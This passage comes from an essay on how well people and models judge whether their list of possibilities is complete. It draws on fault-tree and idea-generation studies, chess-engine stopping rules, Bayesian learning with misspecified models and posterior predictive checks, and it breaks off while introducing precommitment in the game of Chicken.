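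The bound from West's formula covers inattention and unfinished reasoning, but not concepts that a person can't reach by thinking. The formula is about the estimate the person herself would reach on reflection, while DiGiovanni's argument is about the verdict of an ideal reasoner who could weigh all the possible consequences of both actions. These are the same only if her own thinking could eventually take her to every relevant possibility. The mechanic who retired in 1960 could think forever about whether to replace a car's starter motor without ever thinking of the chip in the key. His *R* might be close to zero and the bound tiny, and he would still replace a perfectly good starter motor.

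West says the most convincing examples of reversals are ones where people didn't know important facts at the time. If so, the reversals that the formula covers may be fairly rare, which supports West's claim that deliberation settles down. But a low bound then gives little protection against the reversals that actually happen. West acknowledges this limit and says a person's best guess about how to improve the distant future may still be quite bad.

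### Whether large considerations come first

A person who has been thinking for a while needs some reason to believe that the biggest changes to her view have already happened. West argues that people tend to think first of the considerations they judge most important. For example, someone choosing between two research projects considers how long each would take and how useful the results would be long before she considers which one her friend Bob would find cooler.

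Suppose the first three considerations moved the estimate by 4, 2 and 1, and each later one moves it half as far as the one before. The squares of the remaining movements then add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 1/3, and with *v* = 2 the bound is 1/13. If there is also a 10 percent chance that she has missed something that would move the estimate by 4 in either direction, this adds 1.6 to *R* and raises the bound to about 1/3.

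West admits that Bob's opinion might turn out to be the most important consideration, for instance if he becomes an influential politician. West says that even then, the person was right to leave it until last, given what she believed. That may be fair, but it means that the order of her thoughts reflects what she already considers important, so it is weak evidence about how important the remaining considerations will seem once she has worked through them.

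A consideration can also come late because it is hard to work out. The mechanic could have inferred the blown fuse from the dead horn, and the fuse is no less important than a flat battery just because it takes longer to think of. West's evidence for the claim is that people who think deeply about a question seldom realize something crucial late if they knew all the relevant facts from the start. West says a fully persuasive set of examples is hard to assemble, and DiGiovanni disputes how to classify the examples that both sides have discussed.

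### How to estimate the remaining movement

West suggests estimating *R* with a *stick-breaking* model. The stick represents all the movement that thinking will ever produce, and each new consideration breaks off a share of what is left. If past considerations have typically taken half of the remaining stick, a person can estimate how much remains. An unexpectedly large change raises the estimate of *R*, as at the sixth step of an example West plots. West thinks this takes DiGiovanni's point seriously, because past surprises are used in the formula to forecast future ones.

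Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, *R* accounts for how much each consideration matters, but this makes it harder to estimate. Missing mass can't exceed 100 percent, which is why McAllester and Schapire could prove a bound that holds for every distribution. Considerations have no maximum size, and because *R* squares their sizes, a few huge ones can account for nearly all of it.

Suppose that *v* is 10 and that ordinary considerations give an *R* of 1, so the bound is 1/101. Suppose also that each of the next hundred considerations has a 1 percent chance of moving the estimate by 10, up or down. They add 100 to *R*, which raises the bound to about 1/2. Someone who had already examined twenty considerations of this kind would have an 82 percent chance of having seen no large shift, and could easily conclude from that record that *R* was about 1. The stick-breaking model avoids this problem only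 by assuming that the large pieces come off early, so its estimate of *R* can't independently support that assumption.

West accepts that *R* may be large. If people find a new consideration every day that drastically changes their estimates, the formula puts no useful limit on how confused they may be.

### When a chess engine stops searching

West uses chess to show that a reasoner can act on this kind of estimate. Every oversight in chess is a failure of computation. Taking a pawn may look like the best move, then like a blunder once the player notices that a knight is pinned.

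Stockfish, the leading chess engine, searches deeper with each round and stops based partly on how often its top-ranked move has changed. In West's example, the top-ranked move changes in the sixteenth round, so the engine searches longer. The original move returns to first place in the eighteenth round and is still there in the twentieth, so the engine stops and plays it.

In a comment on the essay, Pedro Afonso objected that Stockfish's rules of thumb work because its developers tuned them on a huge number of games, and new positions usually resemble the old ones. Afonso added that engines can fail badly in unfamiliar positions, and that nobody can assume the future will resemble the past the way chess games resemble one another. West replied that Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution, but agreed that the estimate fed into it depends on familiar conditions and deserves some scepticism.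 In West's view, the comparison with Stockfish shows that the method can work in practice. It also changes the question from whether people can compare two actions at all to how large *v* is relative to *R*, since people can compare them for some values of *v* and *R*.

That reply is right about the inequality, but tuning contributes more to Stockfish's success. Its developers can play thousands of games with different stopping rules and keep the rules that win. An engine also has to save time for later moves, so it may reasonably stop while a reversal is still fairly likely. People trying to improve the distant future never find out whether they stopped thinking too soon.

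Another commenter, Jim Buhler, asked what would have to change in chess for the argument to fail, and suggested hiding some of the opponent's pieces. West thought it would be hard to find a version of chess to which Cantelli's inequality didn't apply. But the inequality can apply and still be little help. If an engine's programmers forgot the *en passant* rule, which lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just moved two squares to land beside it, the engine might choose the same move for a hundred rounds of search and still lose to an *en passant* capture, because deeper search would never include one.

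West proposed testing part of the analogy by running a chess engine with many different settings for how much instability should prolong the search, and seeing how much its play suffers. If the engine plays well only with finely tuned settings, West says, the comparison with chess is weaker. DiGiovanni has suggested a similar test for forecasting, comparing how well different methods perform in fields where crucial considerations have turned up at different rates.

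## How accurately reasoners judge that their lists are complete

Most people stop adding to a list when nothing more comes to mind. Psychologists have tested how well this works in two ways. Most experiments only compare people's lists with longer ones, which measures how complete the lists are. Others compare people's estimates of what is missing with what later turns up, which measures how well people judge completeness. Someone who thinks of three causes out of ten and estimates that about seven are missing would do badly on the first test but well on the second.

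### Branches missing from a fault tree

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), tested whether people notice when some of the branches are missing. Their tree for a car that won't start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Some college students saw this full tree, while others saw a pruned tree without three of the named branches. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw. The instructions included a warning that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities".

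The students who saw the full tree attributed 39 failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief combined, and 7.8 to "all other problems". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8 to "all other problems", but they attributed 14, according to the figures in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

| Branches removed | Who saw the pruned tree | Failures put on "all other problems" | If they had ignored the missing branches | If they had fully allowed for them |
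|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 students | 14.0 | 12.8 | 46.8 |
| Battery, fuel, engine | 26 students | 22.7 | 16.7 | 61.1 |
| Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 mechanics | 21.5 | 9.7 | 44.1 |

The fourth column shows the figures expected if people spread the 100 failures over the remaining branches in the same proportions as those who saw the full tree. The first group of students did almost exactly that. Their figures for the battery, the fuel system and the engine are also within a point of the expected ones, as if no branches were missing. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start than people who saw the full tree did.

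The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, made about a third of the adjustment needed to fully allow for the missing branches. Students who saw the same tree made about 4 percent of it. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems too harsh, but the size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain because only 16 of them saw the pruned tree and 13 saw the full one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject of a pruned tree were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't allow enough for what was missing.

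The "correct" figures in these studies come from other people's opinions, not breakdown records. Mechanics who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 41 failures in 100, while students blamed it for 26, so at least one group must have been wrong. The experiment shows that people give inconsistent answers depending on which branches they see, but it can't show which answers are true.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three explanations for the effect. The first is availability. People judge how common a problem is by how easily they think of examples, and a missing branch no longer prompts any. The second is ambiguity about where a problem belongs. If the tree has no ignition branch, someone who thinks of a worn ignition switch may count it under "battery". The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included the most important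 branches, which would make a small figure for "all other problems" fairly reasonable. But the mechanic can't defend her confidence this way, because she wrote her list of five causes herself.

Doctors also give too little weight to unnamed possibilities. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford University. Half gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above". The others had the same list with three more diagnoses added. On average, doctors with the short list gave a probability of 50 percent to everything other than the two shared diagnoses, while those with the longer list gave it 69 percent. The doctors with the short list came much closer to the right figure than the students did with the fault tree, perhaps because two diagnoses are obviously too few for abdominal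 pain.

### Lists that leave out what people already know

People in these experiments judged lists that somebody else had drawn up, but the mechanic has to judge her own. Charles Gettys and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma spent six years studying how people produce such lists. Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, argues that decision theorists had approached the problem in the wrong order. They usually took the possible actions and outcomes as given and worked out the best choice among them. But a choice can be the best one in a person's model of a problem and still be bad in reality, because the model leaves something out. Gettys thought researchers should first find out how complete people's models are.

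Reasoners' lists turned out to be far from complete. In one early experiment, college students listed an average of 12 actions that might solve a realistic problem, with individual lists ranging from 2 to 35. Gettys and colleagues published an evaluation of this kind of performance in 1987. Engelmann and Gettys (1983) reported in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* that offering people substantial money improved neither the number nor the quality of their ideas.

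To see how experts would do, Engelmann and Gettys asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their own department could keep attracting talented and motivated graduate students. The students had as long as they liked, and most took about an hour and a half. When a student said they had run out of ideas, the experimenter asked for more, because people in earlier studies had been able to continue after saying they were finished. The session ended when the student ran out a second time. The students then had at least a week to write down any further ideas.

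After the experimenters merged duplicates, the 12 lists contained 180 different actions. The average student thought of 26 of them, or 14 percent. The extra week added only about two actions per person, so a student who judged by how few new ideas came during that week would have concluded that hardly any remained. The students covered broad categories much better, and each suggested something in at least four of the five main groups. Ten of the 12 also thought of the action that the group later rated most useful, which was giving students more money. Kornish and Ulrich similarly found that a list of product ideas could cover most of the categories but few of the specific ideas.

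Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people overlook things that matter a great deal to them, as well as things that hardly matter. They asked business students to list every objective relevant to choosing a business school. The students then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of these they had already written down in some form.

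The 62 students who completed the task correctly had already chosen a business school, so the question was not new to them. On average, they ticked 13.6 objectives. They had thought of 6.0 of these themselves and missed the other 7.6. Seventy-one percent had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked as most important, and one in ten had missed the one they ranked first.

Students might have ranked their own ideas higher to look competent. In a second study, Bond and colleagues therefore waited a week before asking for the rankings, so that people would be less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of. The share who had missed their most important objective rose to 35 percent.

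Another study asked 28 students to list their objectives in choosing a summer internship, a decision they were still making. They had a week to think, were reminded halfway through, and were encouraged to consult other people. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the importance of the missed objectives at an average of 6.8 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

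Some of the students' ticks may not reflect what they really wanted, because it is easy to tick a plausible item on a list. Bond and colleagues added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the final questionnaire. Its average rating was only 2.9, so the students weren't rating everything highly. But this doesn't show how carefully they had ticked the master list, because the invented objective wasn't on it. On the other hand, the students were generous when they matched their own objectives to the master list, and stricter matching would have made their lists look even less complete. One student counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as equivalent to having opportunities to meet senior managers.

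Executives at a real company also overlooked many of its objectives. In 1995 Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the aims of Seagate Software, a new business that the disk-drive manufacturer Seagate had assembled from about a dozen firms. In interviews of about an hour each, Keeney prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, then let them revise their lists. Together they named 39 specific objectives, and they agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted to achieve. The average executive had named 14 of the 39, and only one had named more than half.

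Bond and colleagues measured how much people left out of their lists, but didn't ask them how complete they thought the lists were. A student who stopped after seven objectives may have been bored and suspected that there were more. Later experiments give some evidence about what people believed. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tried several ways of getting people to write longer lists. Challenging people to do better worked well when they were also warned that important objectives were missing, and less well without the warning. The objectives added after the warning were no worse than the rest. If people had already believed that their lists had important gaps, they would have learned nothing new from the warning. So some of them had probably stopped because they thought they had the important objectives, even though they could have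 found more.

Naming categories of objectives also helped. A category name gives people a new place to search, and it can work even for someone who is sure nothing is missing. But choosing the names requires knowing roughly where the missing items are, which the experimenters knew and a mechanic working alone may not.

### The feeling of having run out

Lucas and Nordgren (2015), in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, asked people to predict how many more ideas they would have if they kept going. In the first of seven studies, 24 students each listed about 22 things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner in ten minutes. They expected to think of 10 more in another ten minutes but came up with 15. Outside judges rated the later ideas as slightly more original than the earlier ones.

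Most of the other studies followed the same plan, with two periods of four minutes.

| Task | People | Further answers predicted | Further answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanksgiving food and drink | 24 | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| Uses for a cardboard box | 109 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Words made from seven letters | 128 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| Slogans for a burger and fries | 105 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Finding a word that links three others | 75 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
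| Story-based maths problems | 74 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Endings for a comedy scene (comedians) | 45 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The predictions didn't affect how hard people worked. In a separate check, people who made no prediction found as many further uses for a cardboard box as people who did.

The largest error came in the word task, where people had to make words of two to five letters from A, E, N, O, P, S and R. They found about twice as many further words as they expected. They didn't need a new concept or outside information to find these words, because they just hadn't finished searching. There are only 3,612 ways to arrange the letters, so a patient person could have checked them all, as in finite games that can be searched exhaustively.

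Lucas and Nordgren think that people take the difficulty of finding ideas as a sign that few remain. Someone trying to think of a new use for a box fails many times before each success and has little sense of getting closer. In the study where people looked for a word that links three others, those who found the first period harder tended to predict fewer further answers (a correlation of −0.54). When Lucas and Nordgren combined this study with another, such people did find somewhat fewer further answers, but the correlation was much weaker (−0.24). Difficulty is therefore some evidence of how many ideas remain, but people give it too much weight.

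In the last study, people earned two cents for every way they thought of to raise money for a cancer charity. After four minutes they could pay one cent or six cents for another four minutes, in which earlier participants had earned ten cents on average. Of the 91 people, 42 declined. Declining saved them no time, because they had to spend the four minutes on an unrelated task for no extra money. They ended up with 17 cents on average, while people in a comparison group who had to continue ended up with 30. Some of those who declined may have been slower at thinking of ideas, but how difficult the task had felt predicted whether people chose to continue even after Lucas and Nordgren controlled for how many ideas each person already had.

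In later research, Lucas and Nordgren also found that people wrongly expect the quality of their ideas to fall as they continue. They call this the "creative-cliff illusion". The more strongly people expect this decline, the fewer creative ideas they produce, according to a summary in beSpacific's *People underestimate the value of persistence for creative performance*.

None of these people claimed to have a complete list, since they all expected to find more. On the creative tasks, they underestimated how much more by an eighth to a half. The experiments cover only what people could still find by themselves within a few minutes, so they can't measure how well people judge what they would never have thought of.

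Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) came closer to measuring this in *The Illusion of Information Adequacy*. They asked 1,261 people whether a school running short of water should merge with another school. Some participants read all the relevant information, and others read only about half of it, chosen to favour one side. Both groups gave similar ratings to the adequacy of their information and to their own competence to decide. Those with half the information could not have worked out the missing facts about an imaginary school by thinking carefully. They could have noticed that all the arguments favoured the same side and wondered about the other, but they generally didn't become less confident.

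### Whether ability improves the judgement or only the list

Engelmann and Gettys ran the most direct test of whether abler people are better at judging what they have missed. They gave a problem to the 12 graduate students from their first experiment and to 12 undergraduates taking introductory psychology, none of whom were experts on it. In the problem, a Canadian student at the University of Oklahoma doesn't have enough money to live on, and US immigration rules forbid the student to take a regular job. The participants listed every solution they could think of and then estimated how many reasonable ones they had missed.

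The graduates listed about 18 actions each and the undergraduates about 11. The graduates' actions also covered more categories, and the graduates scored nearly twice as high on a standard test of naming unusual uses for common objects. But the two groups gave almost the same estimate of how many solutions were missing, with a median of four for the graduates and five for the undergraduates. An undergraduate who listed 11 actions and thought five were missing would have expected a total of 16, fewer than the average graduate had already listed. The comparison is rough, because the groups were small and some of the graduates' actions may not have been reasonable.

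The graduates' estimates were probably closer to the truth, but this could be only because they had missed less. A person who always estimates that she has missed about five items becomes more accurate as her lists get longer, even if she gets no better at judging what is missing. An able person who says that nothing is missing may therefore be right more often than other people, which is a reason to give her some trust. But we would have reason to trust her more when she feels sure only if her estimates were higher when she had missed more, and an experiment with a single problem can't show whether they are.

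Expertise may not even improve the list much. Engelmann and Gettys compared each list with the best ideas anyone had produced for that problem, and the graduates did about as well on the Canadian student's problem as on the one about their own department. They concluded that general skill at thinking of alternatives probably mattered more than knowledge of the subject. They also cite earlier experiments in which car mechanics and curriculum advisers, working in their own fields, listed possible explanations almost as incompletely as non-experts. But no non-experts tried the problem about the department, so Engelmann and Gettys regard the effect of expertise as unsettled.

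The 45 comedians in Lucas and Nordgren's table came from groups performing at SketchFest, a large American comedy festival, and had about seven years of experience on average. They underestimated how many more ideas they would have by about 12 percent, less than any other group given a creative task. But their task was also different from everyone else's, so experience may not be the reason. Comedians with more training or experience made no better predictions than the others, although a sample of 45 could easily miss a modest improvement. The later research on the creative-cliff illusion found that people who do a lot of creative work are less likely to fall for it. They have many times felt that they were out of ideas and then had a good one, which gives them frequent chances to learn from the mistake.

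Doctors get this kind of correction less reliably, since a patient with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway or go to another hospital. In *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) examined 100 cases of wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis. Mistakes in the doctors' thinking contributed to 74 of them. The most common mistake was *premature closure*, in which a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause, so most of these doctors presumably knew of the disease and could have listed it if they had kept looking.

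Graber and colleagues collected the cases from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, so every case involved an error. They didn't count the many cases in which doctors stop at their first diagnosis and are right. The reviewers also knew the correct diagnosis, which can make an alternative seem more obvious than it was at the time. The study therefore doesn't show how often a doctor who feels finished has missed something. It does suggest that teaching doctors about more diseases would often not prevent missed diagnoses.

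Some of this overconfidence has nothing to do with missing items. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common, so the correct answer was always in front of them. They also gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were right 81 percent of the time, and at a million to one they were right 90 percent of the time. Another group did only somewhat better after a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds. So a mechanic who is too sure that her list is complete may have overlooked the possibility of a gap, or she may be overconfident in general. Checking her confidence on questions that supply all the possible answers would help show which.

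The evidence is therefore weaker that ability and expertise help people judge whether a list is complete than that ability helps them make a better list. The best evidence that they help with the judgement comes from the fault-tree studies, where the mechanics and other knowledgeable people allowed more for the missing branches, but those people were examining a list that somebody else had pruned. A knowledgeable person can recognize that a diagram has no ignition branch, but when she makes her own list, the same lapse that caused a gap can keep her from seeing it.

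### Language models

Tests of language models mostly measure the quality of their output. A model may stop at its first attempt, like the doctors who stopped at an initial diagnosis.

But a model that relies on its first attempt may not believe it is complete. It might stop because it expects a second attempt to add little, or because its instructions didn't call for one. To find out what it believes, a researcher would have to ask it what it has probably left out and compare its answer with what it actually left out.

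Engelmann and Gettys's method could be used to test how accurately models judge the completeness of their lists. A researcher could choose problems for which many people and models have already produced a combined list of possibilities, let a model list possibilities until it considers itself finished, and then ask how many it has missed. With enough problems, the researcher could see whether the model gives higher estimates when it has missed more, which Engelmann and Gettys couldn't do because they used only one problem. The combined list would still lack anything that none of its contributors had thought of, so a model that correctly suspected such a gap would be scored as less accurate.

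## What goes wrong when an incomplete list is treated as complete

A mechanic whose list of possible faults has gaps will still repair most cars, because the fault is usually a common one. When the fault isn't on her list, the harm depends on how she acts on her belief that the list is complete. If she replaces a fuel pump that didn't need replacing, she wastes a few hundred dollars, but if she makes a promise she can't take back, she may lose far more.

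### Confidence that is too high

Suppose the fuel pump now has a probability of 0.90 if one of the mechanic's five causes is to blame. If "something else" should have a probability of 0.30, the pump's probability is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. The pump is still nine times as likely as the other four causes together, so treating the list as complete doesn't change which part she should suspect first.

The omission affects whether she should test the pump before replacing it. Say a conclusive test costs $50, and fitting a pump that the car didn't need wastes $250. If *p* is the probability that the pump is at fault, skipping the test wastes 250 × (1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is less than $50 only if *p* is above 0.80. At 0.90 the expected waste is $25, so she skips the test. At 0.63 it is $92.50, so she should have paid for the test, and skipping it costs her an extra $42.50 on average. Skipping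 it would have been right if the probability of "something else" had been below one ninth.

An experienced mechanic who finds 0.30 too high a starting probability for causes she has never thought of could still reach it after seeing one symptom. If she starts with 0.01 for "something else" and the symptom is 42 times as likely under an unlisted cause as under the listed ones, that probability rises to 0.30.

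*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) gives an extreme example of this growth. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and then fills an urn with 10¹⁵ balls. If the first toss is heads, every ball is marked A except for one marked Z. If the first heads comes on the second toss, every ball is marked B except for one marked Z, and so on through the alphabet. If the first heads comes on the 26th toss, every ball is marked Z. The chance of that is about 1 in 67 million, so a person might leave this possibility off her list. She then draws a ball marked Z. Every theory on her list made this equally improbable, so she still gives a probability of one half to the theory that the first toss was heads. The correct figure is about 1 in 30 million, because the urn is almost certainly full of Z balls.

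Fitelson and Thomason conclude that a reasoner can safely ignore implausible or unknown theories only if she is certain that no unknown theory explains the evidence, or if at least one theory she knows makes the evidence reasonably likely. The mechanic can't be certain that no unknown cause explains what she sees, but she can check whether any of her five causes would have led her to expect it.

Very small probabilities are especially fragile. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

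P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report might put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too low, since one statistical analysis of medical journals estimated that between 1 and 10 papers in every thousand would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

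Some flaws in an argument are arithmetic errors, but others are missing possibilities. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. Kelvin, who also misjudged the age of the Sun, put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats it.

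A safety argument can also have a gap and still be right that the risk is low. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that it had less than 2 chances in a billion per year of creating a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculated that even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than people had assumed, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and found an even lower risk.

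Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an unknown flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report says. But an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room below it, so allowing for mistakes almost always raises it. For the same reason, allowing for mistakes lowers an estimate close to 1, such as the mechanic's 0.90.

### Learning that settles on a falsehood

When a list of hypotheses omits the true one, more evidence can make the reasoner's error worse. Suppose a gambler thinks a coin lands heads either 20 percent or 70 percent of the time, and gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. The coin is actually fair, and she gets 50 heads in 100 tosses.

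Each head is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely on the 70 percent hypothesis as on the 20 percent hypothesis, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 70 percent by 3.5. Each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A head and a tail together multiply the odds by 1.3125, so 50 heads and 50 tails multiply them by 1.3125⁵⁰, or about 800,000. The gambler is now more than 99.999 percent sure that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. If her list had included a fair coin with an initial probability of only one in a thousand, the same tosses would have raised that probability to 92 percent.

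Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general result about this kind of learning. Under certain conditions, as evidence accumulates, a Bayesian's belief concentrates on whichever listed hypotheses are closest to the truth. The distance that matters is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a coin that really lands heads with probability *q*, the distance to the hypothesis that it does so with probability *r* is

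*D*(*r*) = *q* ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)).

This is the average evidence per toss for the truth over the hypothesis, and it is zero only if *r* equals *q*. For a fair coin, *D*(0.2) is about 0.223 and *D*(0.7) about 0.087. The difference is 0.136, so after *n* tosses the odds in favour of 70 percent over 20 percent are typically around *e* to the power 0.136*n*. That is about 800,000 to 1 after 100 tosses and 10⁵⁹ to 1 after 1,000.

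The closest hypothesis by this measure needn't be the closest in the ordinary sense. Suppose a coin lands heads 1 percent of the time, and the gambler's only hypotheses are that it never lands heads and that it does so half the time. The first head rules out "never", although 0 percent is much closer than 50 percent to the true rate. From then on she is certain that the coin is fair. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) explain in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that the hypothesis a reasoner settles on may give wrong values for the quantities a scientist cares about.

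Belief may also never settle. Suppose the only chances of heads on the gambler's list are 30 percent and 70 percent. A fair coin is equally far from both. After 20 more heads than tails, her odds are 23 million to 1 in favor of 70 percent, and they reverse after 20 more tails than heads. In a long series of fair tosses, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so she will forever alternate between being almost certain of one falsehood and almost certain of the other.

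*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends Berk's result to lists too rich to describe with finitely many numbers, so even a very long list doesn't avoid the problem if the truth isn't close to anything on it. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends it to people whose own actions affect what they observe. The hypothesis closest to the truth then depends on how often they take each action, and Berk's result isn't enough to show whether their behaviour ever becomes stable.

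The gambler's probabilities don't show that both of her hypotheses predicted the result badly. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the chance of exactly 50 heads is about 1 in 77,000. If it lands heads 20 percent of the time, the chance is about 1 in 62 billion. For a fair coin, it is about 1 in 13. Bayes' theorem divides each hypothesis's score by the total for the list, so the two probabilities add up to 1 however badly both hypotheses predict, and they reflect only how the hypotheses compare with each other.

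She won't discover her mistake by losing money either, if all she does is update. Suppose she can buy a ticket for 65 cents that pays a dollar if the next toss is heads. She thinks each ticket is worth 70 cents, so she buys one before every toss and loses an average of 15 cents each time. After 1,000 tosses she is about $150 poorer and surer than ever that the tickets are a bargain, because a loss only means that the toss came up tails, and she has already updated on that.

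### Checking the list against the data

A friend watching the gambler might say that 50 heads is a strange result for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. Such a coin gives 50 or fewer heads in only about one in 45,000 sets of 100 tosses. The friend can notice this without having another hypothesis, and so can the gambler if she stops updating and asks whether her favourite hypothesis fits the result.

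Gelman and Shalizi argue that good statisticians do this routinely, even though it lies outside the usual theory of Bayesian learning. After fitting a model, they use it to simulate many data sets and check whether the real one looks like them, which is called a *posterior predictive check*. Bayesian learning assumes that the truth is on its list of possibilities, and the check lets a person who knows it may not be supervise the procedure.

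Gelman and King studied what happens when US states redraw the boundaries of their legislative districts. They first assumed that redrawing shifts the balance between the parties by a constant amount, which left only which party gained and by how much to estimate. When they plotted the data against the model, the states that had redrawn their districts followed a much flatter line than the others. The main effect of redrawing was to reduce whatever bias a state already had, whichever party it favoured. The original model could not represent that effect, so calculating its most probable values more precisely would not have revealed it.

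Gelman and Shalizi mention that by the early twentieth century, physicists knew Newtonian physics would have to change, partly because of oddities in Mercury's orbit, but they didn't yet have relativity to replace it.

A check can detect only the kind of misfit it tests for. Suppose the gambler adds a fair coin to her list, and a trick machine then produces heads and tails in strict alternation. She gets 50 heads in 100 tosses, as she expects. To catch the trick, she would have to count how often the result changes from one toss to the next. It changes 99 times, while a fair coin would average about 50. She is unlikely to count this unless she already suspects a pattern like this. Passing a check, like a failed search, is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing when the probability of detection is low.

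Some models fit almost any data. If the gambler lists every possible bias from 0 to 100 percent, the fitted model will match any number of heads she gets, so she can't use that number to find a mistake. Gelman and Shalizi note that statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks catch enough errors. One problem is that statisticians use the same data to fit the model and to test it. Predicting new data is a harder test, but even new data can't reveal a possibility that hasn't yet had any effect. If a swindler plans to swap the coin after the thousandth toss, the first thousand tosses will look normal.

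A failed check can be useful. Gelman and Shalizi think every model in social science is false, and that enough data would show it. They check a model to learn how it fails and whether those failures would undermine the conclusions they want to draw. A failure may suggest what is missing, as the flatter line did, or it may show only that something is missing.

Statisticians can also limit the damage while the true hypothesis is still missing from the list. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), Yao, Vehtari and colleagues criticize the common practice of averaging the listed models' predictions, weighted by each model's probability. When none of the models is true, they prefer *stacking*, which chooses the weights that make the combined prediction do best on data left out of the fitting. In the gambler's case, stacking gives a weight of 0.6 to the 70 percent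 hypothesis and 0.4 to the 20 percent one, which yields the correct probability of heads, 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. Ordinary averaging gives almost all the weight to the 70 percent hypothesis, so it puts the probability of heads at about 70 percent.

Stacking works well here because the truth lies between the two hypotheses. If the coin landed heads 90 percent of the time, no mixture of the two could predict more than 70 percent heads. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) reports that stacking and similar methods seem to work much better than ordinary averaging when there are separate models to choose among, but big problems remain open.

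### Commitments made too early

The gambler can stop losing money at any time by correcting her list, but a person who has bound herself to a plan may correct hers too late. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

Alice gets −10 if both drivers dare and crash, −1 if she swerves while the other driver dares, and 0 if she dares while the other driver swerves. The other driver, whom Macé and colleagues call the predictor, foresees perfectly how Alice will respond to anything he does. Alice sees his move before making her own.

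If Alice is the kind of person who swerves when the predictor dares, he will dare, and she gets −1. If she will dare no matter what, he will swerve to avoid the crash, and she gets 0. So she does best by committing to dare. The commitment works only if she would keep it even after he had dared, when swerving would be better for her. Decision theorists call an agent *updateless* if it sticks to the policy that looked best at the start, whatever it observes later.

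Now suppose some drivers dare whatever Alice does. Macé and colleagues call them crazy, though such a driver might just have unusual preferences. Let *p* be the probability that Alice is facing one. If she always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, for an average of −10*p*. If she swerves whenever the other driver dares, she gets −1 against either, so swerving is the better policy if *p* is above 1/10.

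| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average if *p* = 1/20 | Average if *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve if the other driver dares | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

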